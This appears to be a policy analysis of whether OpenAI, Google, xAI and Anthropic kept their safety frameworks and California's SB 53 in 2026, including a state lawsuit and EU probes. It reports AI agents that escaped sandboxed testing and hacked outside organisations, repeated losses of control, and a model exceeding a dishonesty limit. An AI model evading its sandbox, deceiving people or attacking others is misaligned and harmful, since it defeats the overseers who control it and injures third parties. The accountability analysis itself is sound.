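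In September, OpenAI rated its new model GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. It is not known to have given that rating to either of the July models, which were the already released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If the unreleased model was an early version of Astra, a reviewer would want to know whether OpenAI paused its development between July and September. If it was a different model, the Astra rating is little evidence of whether OpenAI should have stopped in July.

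The critics' second complaint would be harder for OpenAI to answer with its February argument. Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated independently for days. That appears to satisfy the third condition, so the framework would require the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading.

OpenAI could still argue that it was testing the models and had not deployed them internally on a large scale. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which would help show the scale but not that a test counts as deployment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some protections from models during experiments. This can be justified, because safeguards may hide what a model can do. If OpenAI's framework had defined internal deployment,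 a reviewer could have determined from the test plan whether the test qualified.

By July, the Preparedness Framework was no longer OpenAI's designated document for SB 53, so even a proven breach of it would probably not have violated the law's duty to comply.

### Whether OpenAI promised to publish risk tiers

In September the Midas Project turned to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can enforce. It alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year and had failed to publish a required assessment of the risk of losing control of its models. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not assigned risk tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI released all three after publishing the framework on 28 May, so there was no doubt about which version applied.

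The framework is looser than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to assign each new model a tier from one to three in four categories of risk. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and the document has no tiers for the fourth category, harmful manipulation. OpenAI also commits to "publish details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but it doesn't specify which details.

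The Midas Project could still reasonably argue from the rest of the document that OpenAI must publish the tiers. OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It also writes that it records the results of its risk assessments in a model report, which it identifies as the transparency report that SB 53 requires it to publish. If a tier is one of those results, it belongs in that report.

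OpenAI would answer that SB 53 requires only a summary of the assessments and their results. A summary can explain how dangerous a model is without using the framework's labels. This is the better reading, since neither the law nor the framework mentions publishing the tiers. OpenAI probably did not break the law just by leaving out the tier numbers.

The missing number also makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because the second and third cyber tiers closely match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds. A reader who knew that OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical could work out the tier. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons likewise matches the High threshold for those risks.

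According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss-of-control risk. The company's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for this risk, based on how autonomous a model is and how well it can deceive people and avoid detection. OpenAI describes most of the tiers as exploratory, but it also writes that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from loss of control, without adding the qualifier "where appropriate".

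If OpenAI made no such estimate for Astra, it did not do what its framework describes. If it made one but published nothing about it, the transparency report probably lacked a summary that SB 53 requires, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's best defence would be that it published the substance of an assessment under a heading other than loss of control. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, reported Apollo Research's tests for sabotage and deception, and similar results for the later models could count as details of an assessment.

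OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. That is a fair reason for publishing High and Critical ratings instead of tiers, but it leaves open the question about loss of control. A dated internal estimate for each of the three models would settle that question, but the attorney general would probably have to subpoena it.

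### Google's Deep Think release

Google's dispute was about which model it had released. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations for its 12 February 2026 update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

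A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people appear to have used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

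The inference is plausible but unproven. A company can improve a product by letting the same model reason for longer, and the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro may partly reflect that. The timing of the next launch gives the inference some support, but only Google's deployment records could show which model answered users' questions on 12 February.

Google's first reply would not be a complete defence even if accurate, because the commitment depends on an increase in performance, which an update can bring without replacing the underlying model. Unless the comparison was misleading, a score more than twice as high is hard to call immaterial, so Google would have to rely on its second reply, that it had done more evaluations. If it did them before the launch and they covered the relevant risks, it probably kept its commitment, because the quoted wording requires evaluations and doesn't mention publishing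 them.

The model's identity matters more under SB 53, which requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the report was due on 12 February. Google could have settled most of the dispute by publishing the model's identifier and the dates of the additional tests, neither of which would have revealed a trade secret or helped an attacker.

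### Lapses that companies disclosed themselves

xAI's 2025 dispute was easier to judge because the company published both its limit on dishonesty and the score that exceeded it. An outsider needed no internal access to find a breach, unless the limit was optional, as the phrase "may utilize" allowed xAI to argue. Gallagher rejects xAI's excuse that the model was for coding. She objects that the danger of losing control may be greater with a coding model, because such models act on computers instead of only answering questions. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the 50 per cent limit, at 49 per cent.

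Anthropic, by contrast, acknowledged late evaluations and incomplete testing techniques as lapses in its 2024 review, without anyone having to accuse it. It could measure itself against a numerical deadline, which it applied strictly, counting a delay of only three days as a miss.

That review is good evidence that the reported lapses happened, because a company has little reason to invent them, but it is weaker evidence that there were no others. Anthropic chose what to examine and what to publish, and a late test is much less damaging to admit than a wrong decision about whether a model is dangerous.

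Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's policy, has described why the second kind of mistake may be harder to report. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic might have had to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a decision that favoured the convenient answer would not appear in a list of missed steps, because staff would have completed every step. An outside reviewer would have to look at the test results and any dissenting advice to find it.

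A self-report also carries more legal risk now. If a large developer admits missing a deadline in the framework it uses for SB 53, it admits a violation that the attorney general can penalise. Gallagher describes Anthropic's SB 53 framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If so, Anthropic could report a serious departure from its voluntary policy without admitting to breaking its SB 53 framework. The attorney general could then act only if the company had also misled people about following the voluntary policy.

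### California's investigation of OpenAI

Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such disputes before a company releases a model. Public authorities have become involved only after release, and they did so because of the July incident, not the complaints about frameworks.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the July incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion does not settle whether OpenAI followed its framework, since a developer can break its framework without causing an incident or follow every step and still have one.

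Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. No formal California investigation of Anthropic is known.

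California and OpenAI disagree about how much information OpenAI has handed over. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about, although it told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to share information, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

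If Bonta's description is accurate, the only official who can enforce SB 53 still lacked the internal records he needed to judge compliance, even after using his power to demand them. The lawsuit gives him another way to get them. Bonta also wants civil penalties and an order for OpenAI to stop the risky testing.

Because Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, the court could decide the case without interpreting a safety framework. He would have had some basis for a claim under SB 53. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers released models, but OpenAI writes that the framework also applies "in some cases" to internal models that might get around oversight. A model that escapes its test environment seems to be the kind of case OpenAI meant, though OpenAI could answer that it never specified which cases were included.

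The same document also contains a more concrete statement: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." This means OpenAI runs its models in isolated environments with limited routes out. The July escape does not prove the statement false, because an isolated environment can exist and still fail. But if Bonta can prove that staff knew the isolation was failing, the statement would be much harder to defend, as JinkoSolar's description of its pollution equipment was.

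OpenAI has not been found liable, and the case was in its first weeks in early December.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

By mid-October, the European Commission's AI Office was looking into how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had come to hack other organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. Until it does, neither company faces a formal charge of breaking the AI Act.

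Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Some argue that its research exemption covers internal testing. That argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The companies might also point out that the July attack happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine them, though their duties under the Act had applied since the previous year.

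If the investigations go ahead, the Commission could learn more about compliance than outsiders have in any of these disputes. For Europe, OpenAI commits to assessing its framework at least once a year and to writing a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code of Practice. The Commission could ask for that assessment and any such plan, and compare them with the company's test records. If it found the safeguards inadequate, however, it might never need to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic had followed its own rules.

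As of early December 2026, no court or regulator in California or the European Union is known to have ruled on whether a developer followed its safety framework.
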